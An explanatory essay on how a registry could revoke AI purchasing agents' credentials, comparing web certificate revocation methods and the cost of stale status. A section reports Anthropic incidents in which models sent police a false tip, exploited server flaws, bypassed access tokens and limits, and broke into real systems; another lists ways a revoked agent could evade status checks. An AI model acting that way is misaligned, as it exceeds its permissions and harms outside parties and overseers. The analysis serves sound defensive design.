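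In commerce, the same query would reveal who trades with whom. If suppliers ask the registry about a manufacturer each time its purchasing agent places an order, the registry can count the orders, see when they rise and fall, and work out which suppliers the manufacturer has dropped. This would be especially concerning if the registry belonged to a payment network or marketplace that also sells to those suppliers' competitors. Storing each answer for an hour would hide the number of orders, but not which companies trade with each other.

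Stapling avoids the problem by having the holder fetch its own status. The website asks the authority for a signed statement of its certificate's status and sends it to each visitor with the certificate. The visitor checks the authority's signature without contacting the authority. An agent could likewise staple a status statement to each order, using the same statement for all its suppliers until it expired. The registry would learn that the agent was active, but not where it was buying.

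Stapling is useful against a thief who has copied a credential's key. Once the registry revokes the credential, it stops signing statements that the credential is good, so the thief can use only the last such statement until it expires. APNIC asks why a website would ever staple proof that its own certificate is no good. An honest website would get a new certificate instead.

However, the counterparty has to require a statement, because otherwise the thief will leave it out. Web engineers created an optional certificate marker, "must-staple", that tells browsers to refuse the certificate if it comes without a recent status. The marker was not widely adopted. According to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024), few browsers supported it even after many years, and popular web servers implemented stapling in ways that could take a website offline.

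Stapling has a better chance of working for agents than for websites. A supplier can make it a condition of trade, which a website's visitor cannot do, and an operator can update its own agents' software. If the registry issued a new statement every five minutes, it would sign 288 a day for each operator. For 10,000 operators, that is about 33 signatures a second, a small load for a service that already runs around the clock.

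### How Let's Encrypt shut down OCSP

Let's Encrypt announced its timetable in December 2024. On 7 May 2025 it stopped putting the address of its status service in new certificates and began refusing all requests for must-staple certificates. It switched off the service on 6 August. Because its certificates lasted no longer than 90 days, every certificate that contained the address had expired by then, so the shutdown didn't break any of them.

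Besides privacy, Aas mentions the considerable resources the service consumed every year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists, the oldest method. The size of the lists is less of a problem than it was, because browser makers have learned to compress them and certificate lifetimes are getting shorter.

### Certificates that expire within a week

If a certificate lasts only a few days, the authority can withdraw its approval by refusing to renew it. Langley proposed this about 15 years ago. According to APNIC's article of April 2026, no one has done it since, at least to the writer's knowledge.

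That was out of date, because McPherrin (2026) had announced in January, in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, that any Let's Encrypt customer could get a certificate valid for 160 hours, or just over six days. Customers have to choose the short version, and Let's Encrypt does not plan to make it the default. It plans to cut its default lifetime to 45 days over a few years, and by 2029 no public authority may issue a certificate for more than 47 days, according to the security researcher Scott Helme (2026).

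A supplier that never checked status and relied on expiry alone could lose these amounts to a thief who stole the key of a newly issued credential:

| Lifetime | Orders accepted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 43,200 | $8,640,000 |
| 47 days | 22,560 | $4,512,000 |
| 160 hours | 3,200 | $640,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 | $4,000 |

APNIC doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 will make the web much safer, because attackers now finish within minutes. That objection is fair when a thief wants to copy a database or a set of passwords. But a thief who abuses a purchasing agent gains a little with each order, so halving the credential's lifetime halves the most the thief can take.

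Short-lived credentials require the issuer to be working whenever they come up for renewal. Let's Encrypt halted issuance on 8 May 2026. The website-management company mySites.guru (2026) explained at the time that websites with valid certificates kept working, and that most were set to renew 30 days before expiry, so a few hours' outage rarely mattered. In a similar outage, an agent with a one-hour credential would have to stop buying within the hour. A registry that issued 24-hour credentials and renewed them every 12 hours could be down for 12 hours without stopping anyone's orders, and a thief could spend at most $96,000 after it refused to renew.

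A registry can cut off a suspended operator by refusing to renew its credential, but only if the renewal software checks the registry's sanctions records each time. Let's Encrypt's users mostly renew automatically by proving that they control a domain name. If an agent registry's software similarly checked only that the operator still had its key, it would renew a suspended operator's credential every 12 hours.

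### Sending every browser the revocations in advance

Browser makers instead collected revocations centrally and sent them to users before they were needed. Chrome began doing this in 2012 with a list called a CRLSet, delivered through its normal update system. To hide a revocation from Chrome, an attacker must block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas they only have to block an online query during the attack.

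Google kept the list small by leaving out most revocations. Langley writes that the vast majority are administrative, such as when a website has closed, and that Google would prefer lists that give reasons so that Chrome could filter them.

Published figures for the number of revocations on Chrome's list vary widely. Mozilla's figure from August 2025 is 35,000, about 1% of the four million revocations then in force. An APNIC article from April 2026 gives 1,081, but that count is probably several years older than the article. The same passage places Chrome's announcement "almost a decade ago" and gives a total of 1,062 revocations for Let's Encrypt, yet the article also prints a single Let's Encrypt list from 2026 that has 1,562. Mozilla's figure is the better one for recent years.

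Mozilla opposes any filtering of revocations. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, and Mozilla suspects that some website owners don't want to disclose a break-in. When certificate authorities give reasons, they use them inconsistently. Chrome's method may therefore omit revocations for stolen keys along with those for closed websites.

#### How CRLite compresses the list

Firefox's system, CRLite, includes every revocation that Mozilla can find. It fits them into a small file by exploiting the fact that Mozilla knows nearly all the certificates in existence, good and bad, from public registers called Certificate Transparency logs. Schanck, the Mozilla engineer who designed the current version, describes a two-stage method:

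1. Mozilla builds a filter that flags every revoked certificate. To save space, the filter also flags some good certificates by accident.
2. Mozilla runs all known good certificates through the filter to find the false alarms.
3. It builds a second table that holds one bit for each flagged certificate, to separate the revoked ones from the false alarms.
4. Firefox downloads both parts. It treats a certificate as revoked only if the filter flags it and the second table confirms it.

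The saving is easy to work out. In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. A plain table with one bit for each would need 908 million bits, or about 114 MB. A filter that spends *k* bits on each revoked certificate wrongly flags about one good certificate in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. With *r* revoked certificates and *g* good ones, the total size in bits is roughly:

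*rk + r + g/2<sup>k</sup>*

For *k* = 6, the filter takes 48 million bits and wrongly flags about 14 million good certificates. The second table needs another 22 million bits to cover the 8 million revoked certificates and the 14 million false alarms, which brings the total to 70 million bits, or 8.8 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by treating each authority's certificates separately. This saves space because some authorities revoke a much larger share than others, and a group with few revocations takes very little space.

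Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. As of that August, Firefox downloaded a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours, for an average of 300 kB a day in total. Downloading all the ordinary revocation lists daily would have taken a thousand times as much data. Secure connections also got faster because Firefox no longer had to wait for OCSP answers. The median setup time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite took over 80% of checks.

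#### What CRLite misses

CRLite reads only revocation lists, so it misses any revocation that an authority reports only through OCSP. The security researcher Hanno Böck pointed this out on Mozilla's mailing list in June 2025, in *Limitations of aggreated CRL revocation checks*. Some authorities' certificates contained no address for a list, and Böck warned that most users would not notice if an authority revoked one of these certificates.

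Mozilla requires every authority that Firefox trusts to disclose revocation lists covering all its certificates, whether or not the certificates mention the lists, and CRLite fetches the disclosed lists every 12 hours. This narrows the gap in coverage, but CRLite can still lack data on certificates from an authority that breaks the rule and on certificates that Mozilla doesn't know about. In Schanck's tests with a preview version of Firefox, CRLite had data on 93% of the certificates that users encountered.

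APNIC's trial in April 2026 is harder to reconcile with Mozilla's description. Its writer obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate, revoked it the same day, confirmed that it was on Let's Encrypt's list, and visited the website 48 hours after revoking it. Firefox, Chrome and Safari all connected without a warning. Chrome's result is unsurprising, because it carries only about 1% of revocations. Firefox should have detected the revocation, since Mozilla collects the lists every 12 hours and Firefox updates just as often. One certificate on one computer cannot show how often this happens, and the article does not identify the cause. But in 48 hours the purchasing agent would have placed 960 orders worth $192,000, so an agent registry should routinely revoke a dummy credential and measure how long real suppliers go on accepting it.

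### Status lists for verifiable credentials

W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force have each designed a compact list for credentials of the kind that agents are likely to carry. W3C's is called Bitstring Status List and the IETF's is Token Status List. They work in nearly the same way:

1. The issuer gives each credential a numbered position on a long list of bits, and writes the list's address and the position into the credential.
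2. To revoke the credential, the issuer changes the bit at that position from 0 to 1.
3. The issuer compresses the list, signs it, and publishes it with a time limit.
4. The counterparty downloads the whole list and looks up the one position it needs.

The smallest list W3C allows has 131,072 positions and takes up 16 kB before compression. A supplier that downloaded it every five minutes would use less than 5 MB a day. The list can therefore be nearly as fresh as an online query if the issuer signs a new version that often. If the issuer lets suppliers keep a list for nine days, the exposure is $864,000 again.

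Both the W3C and IETF designs can record suspensions, which web revocation lists in practice cannot. The W3C design uses separate lists for suspension and revocation, while the IETF design allows up to eight bits per credential, so one entry can mark a credential as valid, invalid or suspended. When the registry lifts a suspension, suppliers learn of it at their next download.

The host of the list can see that a supplier is checking one of 131,072 positions, but not which one. This privacy depends on the issuer's honesty, because an issuer that gave each operator a separate list could track every check. A supplier that has seen a credential can also keep checking its position long after the trade has ended, and so find out if the registry later suspends the former customer. This is an intrusion if the credential belongs to a private person, but many suppliers would say that the status of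 a company selling purchasing services ought to be public anyway.

### The methods compared

The dollar amounts are the most that the supplier could lose after the registry has decided to revoke.

| Method | How old the answer may be | What must be online | Data to fetch | Who learns which parties deal with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | 9 days in APNIC's example ($864,000) | The list's host, at each download | The whole list; about 300 MB for the entire web | Nobody, if many holders share a list |
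| Online query (OCSP) | 7 days in APNIC's example ($672,000) | The status service, at each new query | One short answer per certificate | The issuer, and anyone who can read the query |
| Stapling | As long as the stapled answer is valid; 5 minutes is feasible ($333) | The status service, when the holder renews its answer | One short answer, sent with the credential | Nobody else |
| Short-lived certificate | 160 hours at Let's Encrypt ($640,000) | The issuer, at each renewal | None | Nobody else |
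| CRLite | About a day after the issuer's list appears ($96,000) | Mozilla's servers, at each update | 300 kB a day | Nobody else |
| W3C or IETF status list | As long as the issuer allows; 5 minutes is feasible ($333) | The list's host, at each download | Up to 16 kB for the smallest W3C list | Nobody, if many holders share a list |

For the purchasing agent, a stapled statement or a status list would work best. Either can keep losses after a decision to revoke to a few hundred dollars without revealing the supplier's customers. The supplier still needs a rule for when no status arrives, and a rule of refusing those orders will block more of them when answers expire every five minutes.

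### Notices that nobody processed

Status can also go stale before it reaches the issuer. When one body imposes a sanction and another controls the credential, the second has to learn of the sanction and act on it. In the US, for example, a state can suspend a visiting driver's right to drive on its roads, but only the driver's home state can withdraw the licence.

On 11 May 2019, police in Connecticut arrested a truck driver with a Massachusetts licence on suspicion of driving under the influence of drugs. The driver refused a urine test, which led to a suspension in Connecticut under that state's law. On 21 June the same driver, impaired by several drugs, crossed the centre line of a road in New Hampshire and hit a group of motorcycles, killing seven people. The Massachusetts licence was still in force at the time of the crash, 41 days after the arrest.

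Connecticut entered the suspension in an electronic system that alerts other states, according to the NTSB's federal crash report, *Collision Between Pickup Truck with Trailer and Group of Motorcycles* (2020), and its published summary. The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles received the alert and did not act on it. An employee opened the driver's record and closed it after seven seconds, according to interim findings from an audit the state commissioned from the firm Grant Thornton, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2019). The employee later told investigators that they had never done the task before and had no training for it.

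Other notices got even less attention. New England Public Media (2019) reported that in March 2019 an auditor at the state's transport department found more than 12,000 unprocessed notices from other states in a digital inbox, of which only about 2,500 were unique. When the auditor asked who supervised them, the head of the responsible unit replied, "Nobody." The auditor drafted a warning in April, two months before the crash. The registry had also been storing notices of convictions and suspensions since March 2018 without acting on them, and CBS News put the total at 45,000.

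In its final audit, Grant Thornton blamed a lack of effective operational control and poor risk management. The Massachusetts Legislature later disputed some of the firm's findings, but its own inquiry concluded that for five years before the crash the registry had seriously departed from its main job, public safety. The NTSB found that the driver's impairment caused the crash and that the registry's failure contributed to it. It also concluded that Massachusetts would have revoked the licence before 21 June if the state had had effective systems for processing such notices.

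An employer who had checked the licence that morning would have received an up-to-date answer from the right registry that the licence was valid. That answer would have been wrong, and stapling or a five-minute status list would only have delivered it faster. A registry can search its own records at 08:55 and still have three months of another body's notices unopened, so a standing attestation should also give the date of the newest notice the registry has processed from each source.

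Massachusetts was not unusual, as slides on the investigation from UGPTI, a transport research institute, mention problems in at least six jurisdictions. After the crash, Rhode Island told Massachusetts that it would send 22,500 notices of infractions, some from 2017, that it had never sent before. A Rhode Island spokesman objected that the state had already put the information in a national database, CommonWealth Beacon reported. Each state could therefore believe that the other was responsible, since Rhode Island had published the information and Massachusetts was waiting to receive it.

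The federal rule gives a state up to ten days to notify the driver's home state after a suspension. For the purchasing agent, a ten-day delay would cost $960,000 even if everyone followed the rule. Agent registries that agree to honour each other's sanctions could act much faster by exchanging signed, machine-readable notices and suspending automatically while a person reviews the case. They would still need a unit that handles all outside notices, named staff responsible for them, and a daily report to management on unprocessed notices, as Massachusetts introduced after the crash.

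### How long it takes to notice a misbehaving agent

A registry can't revoke anything until someone notices that an agent has gone wrong. Few organisations publish how long noticing takes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done so for several cases, and the delays were long.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information when it had none. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the false tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

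Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It also covers models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

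The model's instructions help explain why such a case is easy to miss. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An alarm that went off only when a model broke an explicit rule might therefore have missed it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic could not yet tell which agents to suspend, so it in effect suspended them all by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

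The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to investigate and notify the police, so detection alone took less time. Another case took longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling material for an outside evaluator.

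Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic had complete records of what its models had done, but it took about seven months to find one break-in because nobody had looked at the right records. An outside registry would not have these records, so it would depend on the operator to search them and report any findings.

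These were internal tests, with no customer waiting for a delivery or paying a bill. A manufacturer that receives valves it never ordered should notice sooner, perhaps when its accountants match invoices to orders at month's end. But 30 days of orders come to $2.88 million. Matching invoices daily would cut the possible loss to $96,000, saving almost $2.8 million, while cutting the supplier's status cache from an hour to five minutes would save less than $4,000.

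The supplier may be the first to notice a problem, because it sees the odd quantities and receives the complaints. A registry should therefore accept reports from counterparties as well as operators, and record when each report arrived and when the registry acted on it. Suppliers could then measure how long the registry takes to decide, instead of judging it only by how quickly its status service responds.

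## Missing answers and skipped checks

A status list that the registry renews every five minutes protects the supplier only if the supplier downloads it. When the registry is down, or something on the network blocks the request, the supplier has to decide about the next order without knowing the credential's status. A supplier that soft-fails accepts the credential anyway. In a two-hour outage, it would accept 40 orders from the purchasing agent without knowing whether the agent's operator was still approved. A supplier that hard-fails refuses the credential, and in the same outage would turn away $8,000 of business, most likely from a buyer in good standing.

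Nearly all browsers chose to soft-fail. Google's engineers then concluded that a soft-fail check was not worth making at all.

### The case against checking

Adam Langley made this case in 2012 on his blog, ImperialViolet, when Google was planning to switch off Chrome's online checks. He expanded it in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). The argument runs:

1. Someone who has stolen a website's key can profit from it only by posing as the website, which means intercepting traffic between the website and its visitors.
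2. Anyone who can intercept that traffic can also block the browser's query to the certificate authority.
3. A browser that soft-fails accepts the certificate when its query gets no answer.
4. The check therefore stops nobody.

Langley compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it may work 99% of the time but fails during an attack.

The weakest step is the claim that an interceptor can also block the query. It holds for a thief who runs a fake Wi-Fi network or works at the victim's internet provider, since all the victim's traffic passes through equipment the thief controls. It also holds for a government that controls the cables into a country. But a thief near the website's servers, or one who has redirected its domain name, may have no access to the path between the victim and the authority.

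Langley argued that the check fails against this thief too. The thief can staple a "good" answer that the authority signed before the revocation. Such answers stay valid for days, and owners usually notice a redirected domain sooner than that. A thief who controls the website can also pass an authority's test of ownership and get a new certificate. If the owner finds that certificate and asks the authority to revoke it, the thief can go to another authority.

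Hard-fail would have closed the gap, but Langley thought browsers could not adopt it. Some queries fail at random, so users would see more errors. Many hotels block all traffic except their own login page until a guest signs in. That page often has a certificate, which the browser can't check while other traffic is blocked, so a hard-failing browser would refuse to open the page it needs to get online. An attacker could also take down many websites by flooding one authority's status service, and Langley doubted that the authorities could afford to defend themselves.

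Later measurements support the worry about relying on one service. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of querying 536 status services every hour from six places around the world for four months in 2018. Of the services, 36.8% had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. During a two-hour failure at the authority Comodo, clients in three of the six places could not get a status for about 163,000 of the web's million most popular domains. If browsers had hard-failed, many visitors without a stored answer would have lost access to those websites.

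The security website GRC objected that soft-fail checks could still help, because a user who had downloaded and stored a revocation list on a safe network could later be protected from an attacker in a café. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2014), Langley replied that browsers preferred to query one certificate at a time, so most users would have no stored list. He added that GRC's point was an argument for sending revocations to browsers in advance. He estimated that covering all 4.2 million revocations he had found would take 39 MB, and that this would rise to about 300 MB within five years as the number of revocations grew to 35 million. Mozilla's count in August 2025 was still about four million.

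### The certificate authorities' reply

The certificate authorities pressed browser makers to resume checking. In *Certificate lifetimes*, a thread on an industry mailing list, Kirk Hall of Entrust Datacard wrote that the authorities would be happy with soft-fail (Hall, 2017). Hall argued that if 10% of queries got no timely answer, browsers could still warn users about revoked certificates in the other 90%.

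Markham (2017), of Mozilla, answered with Langley's comparison to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Hall's 90% figure applies during an attack only if queries fail at the same rate then as at other times. If an attacker decides which queries fail, a check that works 90% of the time on average may never work during an attack.

The best reply came from Robin Alden of Comodo (2017), who conceded that a victim in the same coffee shop as the attacker is "toast", but noted that an attacker in the website's data centre can't interfere with the connection between the visitor and the certificate authority. So the check "doesn't always work when you need it", but it sometimes does. Wilson (2017), of DigiCert, agreed that it depends on the type of attack.

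Alden was right about the path, but his message did not address the old stapled answers or the newly issued certificates that Langley had described three years earlier. Soft-fail checking therefore helps against an attacker who can't block the query, has no recent "good" answer left, and can't get another certificate. That benefit is much smaller than Hall's 90%.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. The thread was about shortening certificate lifetimes, which would have meant more work for the authorities' customers. Effective revocation would have weakened the case for shorter lifetimes. Browser makers did not want to annoy their users. Mozilla had already explained why it would not force websites to staple when another Comodo employee told browser makers that they could move to hard-fail any time they liked (Smith, 2017). Markham wrote that Mozilla was unwilling to slow down over 85%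 of the internet for its users and block 1–3% of it to change how websites behaved.

Langley made an exception for signed software. An attacker can email someone a malicious program with a stolen signature without intercepting any of the victim's traffic. If the victim's computer checks the signature online, the attacker must also block that query, which is much harder than sending an email. Soft-fail checking is worthwhile in this case because being able to present the credential doesn't give the attacker control over the network.

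### What browsers did in 2015 and what they do now

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough study of this period. Liu and colleagues collected about five million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the public internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, and then checked each one's status daily. Authorities had revoked more than 8% of them, an unusually high share because of the Heartbleed bug of 2014. The normal level was about 1%, according to the slides they presented with the paper.

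To test browsers, the researchers set up their own certificate authority and 244 websites, each with a different combination of revoked certificates, status methods and failures. In some tests the status server did not exist or never replied, and in others it answered "unknown". They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system:

- No browser, with its default settings, checked every certificate and refused whenever a status was missing.
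- Internet Explorer 11 was the only one that always refused when it could not get the status of the website's own certificate.
- Chrome made online checks mainly for a more expensive class of certificate, for which authorities verify the owner's identity more thoroughly.
- No mobile browser checked anything. The Android browsers asked websites for a stapled status and then ignored it, even if it was "revoked".

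Most desktop browsers also treated "unknown" as "good". An agent's counterparty should not do the same, because a registry that returns "unknown" is working but does not recognise the credential, which is a much worse sign than a failed connection.

Liu and colleagues describe a deadlock in which website administrators see no need to revoke because browsers rarely check, and browser makers see no need to check because administrators rarely revoke. They favoured hard-fail, partly because it would lead customers to pressure authorities with unreliable services. In *Draft Ballot 185* (Hall, 2017), Kirk Hall disputed that there was a consensus against browser checks, citing a 2015 paper that appears to be this study.

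These results are now out of date. In 2023 the industry body that sets the rules for certificates made online queries optional for certificate authorities and revocation lists compulsory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Firefox on desktop computers now uses the compressed CRLite list, and in 2025 Mozilla called Firefox the first and only browser with fast and comprehensive checking. A proposed release note in Mozilla's development records marked Firefox for Android as unaffected, so the improvement did not reach phones at launch. Chrome has changed less. It still doesn't generally make online checks, although a company can turn them on for its staff, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind it.

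Browser makers never found an acceptable way to reject certificates when a live revocation check went unanswered. Mozilla instead made missing answers rare by sending revocation data to browsers in advance. A supplier can similarly keep a copy of the registry's status list, which lets it continue checking credentials during any outage that ends before the copy expires.

### Why Must-Staple did not spread

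The Must-Staple marker was the most direct answer to Langley's argument. A Mozilla wiki page describes how an attacker can get around ordinary stapling by leaving out the stapled status and blocking the browser's own query, so that the browser soft-fails and accepts the certificate. The marker makes the browser hard-fail if no status is stapled, but only for websites whose owners have requested the marker.

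Few certificates carried the Must-Staple marker. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it on 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.03%, and Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of them. They tested browsers by putting a marked certificate on a website that deliberately stapled no OCSP response. Only Firefox on desktop computers and Android rejected it. The other browsers, including Firefox on iPhones, connected without checking the certificate's status with the authority, according to APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019).

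Website owners also had reason to fear the marker, because faults in their server software could lock visitors out. When Apache, a popular server program, failed to get a new status, it threw away the old one even if it was still valid. At other times it kept sending expired statuses. Nginx, a rival program, sent the first visitor no status.

Chrome's engineers gave the same reason for not enforcing it. In *Feature request* (osiris..., 2016), a thread on their mailing list, Ryan Sleevi wrote that most servers would send some of their users unusable stapled responses. He added that visitors' computers often have wrong clocks, and that site owners would get no report when visitors were turned away. The requester objected that site owners should be free to take that risk. By 2019 Google had closed the request as "Won't Fix".

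Chung and colleagues were optimistic because only a few browser makers, server developers and large authorities would have had to act. But Let's Encrypt stopped issuing marked certificates in 2025. The same year, a large hosting company dropped stapling after checking that no active customer used the marker, according to WordPress VIP's *ending ocsp stapling support* (2025). In *F-PKI*, Chuat and Krähenbühl (2021) conclude that a security improvement should not require every web server to change, because authorities with an incentive adopt new schemes more readily than website owners do.

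For agents, the software that fetches the stapled status matters as much as the rule that requires it. The software should request a new statement well before the old one expires, and keep using the old one if the registry doesn't respond. If each statement is valid for an hour and the purchasing agent fetches a new one every five minutes, the agent could keep buying through an outage of about 55 minutes. But a thief with a newly issued statement could place $4,000 of orders after a revocation, compared with about $333 on average if statements lasted five minutes.

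### Whether a revoked agent can block the check

Langley's argument depends on the attacker being between the browser and the website. In the purchasing example, the party misusing the credential is the customer. When an order arrives, the supplier's server queries the registry over its own connection, which neither a suspended operator nor a thief with the operator's key would normally control. This is much closer to the emailed program than to the fake Wi-Fi network, so even soft-fail checks should catch most revoked agents.

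Most of Langley's objections to hard-fail are also weaker here. A supplier's server won't have its status checks blocked by a hotel login page. A browser has to decide within about a second, but a supplier that ships parts in the afternoon can retry the check several times before then. An attack on the status service is still a danger, and the danger would grow if many suppliers hard-failed on the same registry.

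A revoked agent could still get around the check in several ways:

- **It controls where the supplier asks.** An authority writes the status address into a web certificate and signs it, so the holder can't change it. But if an operator or principal issues its own agent's credential, it may also choose the address and run the server behind it. It could then switch the server off.
- **It staples an old answer.** If the supplier skips its own query whenever it receives a valid statement, the agent can use one from before the revocation until it expires.
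- **It floods the registry.** An operator facing suspension could pay someone to overload the status service and then go on buying from suppliers that soft-fail.
- **It waits for an outage.** Anyone can query a registry to see whether it is down. A revoked agent could save its orders for that moment.

Suppliers can block the first route by getting the revocation list's address from the registry. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) requires the counterparty to take this address from a record that the registry has signed, and to check the registry's signature on the list itself. Any number of servers can then host the list without being able to forge it.

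Ratify, another agent-credential project, has the principal sign the revocation list for the credentials it has granted. This is sensible for authority, because only the principal can cancel its own mandate. It would be useless for good standing, because a suspended operator would have to publish its own suspension. The operator would not even need to withhold the list, since it could keep signing new ones that omit the suspension.

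Suppliers can remove most of the advantage a revoked agent gains by waiting for a registry outage if they hold every agent to its usual order rate while the registry is down. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is revoked and every agent normally places 20 orders an hour. A revoked agent that orders only during outages, but at the normal rate, still accounts for only one in 1,000 of the orders that arrive then. It would have to place about 2,000 orders an hour to account for 9% of them.

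### What a missing answer implies

A supplier should be more suspicious of a missing answer if revoked agents can cause one. The following calculation, which does not come from Langley or his critics, assumes that one agent in 1,000 is revoked and that 1% of queries about honest agents fail. It also assumes that the supplier earns $20 by accepting an order from an honest agent and loses $1,000 by accepting one from a revoked agent, because several shipments go out before anyone notices.

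Out of 100,000 agents, 100 are revoked and 99,900 are honest. Queries fail for 999 of the honest ones.

| | Revoked agents always cause silence | Silence is unrelated to revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked agents with no answer | 100 | 1 |
| Honest agents with no answer | 999 | 999 |
| Chance that a silent agent is revoked | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Average result of accepting | $73 loss | $19 gain |
| Better choice | Refuse | Accept |

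The supplier breaks even when the chance of revocation is 20/1,020, or about 2%, which happens if revoked agents can prevent an answer in about one attempt in five. Langley and the certificate authorities could therefore both be right, but about different kinds of attacker. A supplier that chooses its own status address and queries over its own connection is probably much closer to the right-hand column. A supplier that relies only on stapled statements is closer to the left-hand column, because the agent decides whether to include one.

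A supplier can combine the two methods by querying the registry directly whenever a stapled statement is missing. If each method independently fails for 1% of honest orders, both fail for one in 10,000, which for the purchasing agent would be one order every three weeks. But the failures would not be fully independent, because a long registry outage would cause both.

The less reliable the registry is, the less a supplier can infer from silence, because more honest queries fail. If 0.1% of honest queries failed, half of the silent agents in the left-hand case would be revoked ones. If 5.7% failed, that share would drop to 1.7%, and the supplier would do slightly better by accepting silent agents, even though revoked agents always blocked the check. An unreliable registry therefore makes soft-fail a reasonable choice, which benefits attackers.

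A failure rate of 1% is plausible. Chung and colleagues found an average failure rate of 1.7% across the status services they queried. Their averages for individual locations range from 2.2% to 5.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower overall average, but all are above 1%. Large companies may do much better. In about 60 hours of logs from two sites of the content delivery network Akamai, every query that reached an authority succeeded.

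### How much to accept without an answer

Unlike a browser, a supplier can accept an order and delay the shipment until the registry answers, so hard-fail usually delays a sale rather than losing it. If holding an order costs $2 in handling and late delivery, holding is worthwhile when the expected loss from shipping (the chance of revocation multiplied by the amount at risk) is more than $2.

| Amount at risk | Expected loss if silence is unrelated | Expected loss if revoked agents always cause silence | What to do |
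|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.02 | $1.82 | Ship |
| $200 | $0.20 | $18 | Hold if the agent could have caused the silence |
| $1,000 | $1 | $91 | Hold if the agent could have caused the silence |
| $20,000 | $20 | $1,820 | Hold |

On these assumptions, the supplier should ship an order when less than about $22 is at risk and hold it when more than $2,000 is. Between those amounts, it should hold the order if the agent could have caused the missing answer. It also needs to limit the total value of unchecked orders from each operator, because an agent could otherwise split a large purchase into small ones. A limit of $1,000 would allow the purchasing agent five orders, or 15 minutes of buying.

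Some sellers can't hold orders because they deliver at once, as with software downloads. They must either accept or refuse, and the better choice depends on the ratio of possible loss to gain. With the same probabilities, accepting is better in both cases if the possible loss is less than about ten times the gain, and refusing is better in both if it is more than about 1,000 times the gain.

Singla's draft protocol also adjusts checks to risk, but it varies the age of the status and never allows a missing one. It sorts operations into tiers:

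- For tier 1, the counterparty may use a stored revocation list until the list expires, at most 15 minutes after the registry issued it. If it can't get a fresh list, it must reject the request.
- For tier 2, the default for sensitive operations, it must query the registry on every request and may not store the answer. If the registry is unreachable, it must deny the request.
- Tier 3, for regulated or high-value settings, adds a check of the certificates that secure the connection between the two parties.

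The draft gives a registry up to 15 minutes to add a new revocation to its list, so in the worst case a tier 1 counterparty could keep accepting a revoked agent for nearly 30 minutes. In that time, the purchasing agent would place about ten orders, worth $2,000.

An operation's tier depends on the type of permission involved, not the amount. The draft's catalogue has a single permission for financial transactions "up to specified limits", so a $20 purchase and a $20,000 purchase would get the same check. A rule based on permissions is easier to standardise because every counterparty reaches the same result. The draft also treats picking a lower tier for speed or availability as a violation. But a permission-based rule would make a supplier deny a $20 order that it could safely have shipped.

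The tier 2 rule also makes the most sensitive operations depend on the service that is easiest to attack. Copies of a signed list can stay available on many servers while the registry is under attack, but a live query needs the registry to respond. For a purchase, a list that is a few minutes old and a short hold on the shipment would probably protect the supplier as well as a live query, and would reveal less about who trades with whom. A live query is easier to justify for actions that nobody can delay or undo, such as an instant payment.

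The draft also lets a counterparty subscribe to revocation notices as a supplement to lists and live queries. The registry must start sending these notices within five seconds. On their own, they would soft-fail, because a subscriber that receives none can't tell whether nothing has happened or its connection is broken. After three failed deliveries in a row, the registry marks the subscription as degraded, and the subscriber must return to lists or live queries.

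Singla's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it, and the draft expires on 12 December 2026. Other projects leave more to the counterparty. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, for example, lets each client be set to allow or reject agents when its revocation list is out of date. Experience with browsers suggests that many clients would be set to allow them, because customers notice a refused order immediately, while a missed revocation may never be discovered.

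### Suppliers that never ask

A supplier that never queries the registry will accept revoked agents, however well the registry works. Whether it checks depends on what a check costs and who bears the loss when it accepts a revoked agent.

On the web, revocation checks slowed pages, and browser makers risked losing users if they blocked a page that another browser would open. Visitors were the ones who bore the loss if someone stole their passwords. A parts supplier has a better reason to check, because it loses the parts itself if the manufacturer refuses to pay for orders that a thief placed.

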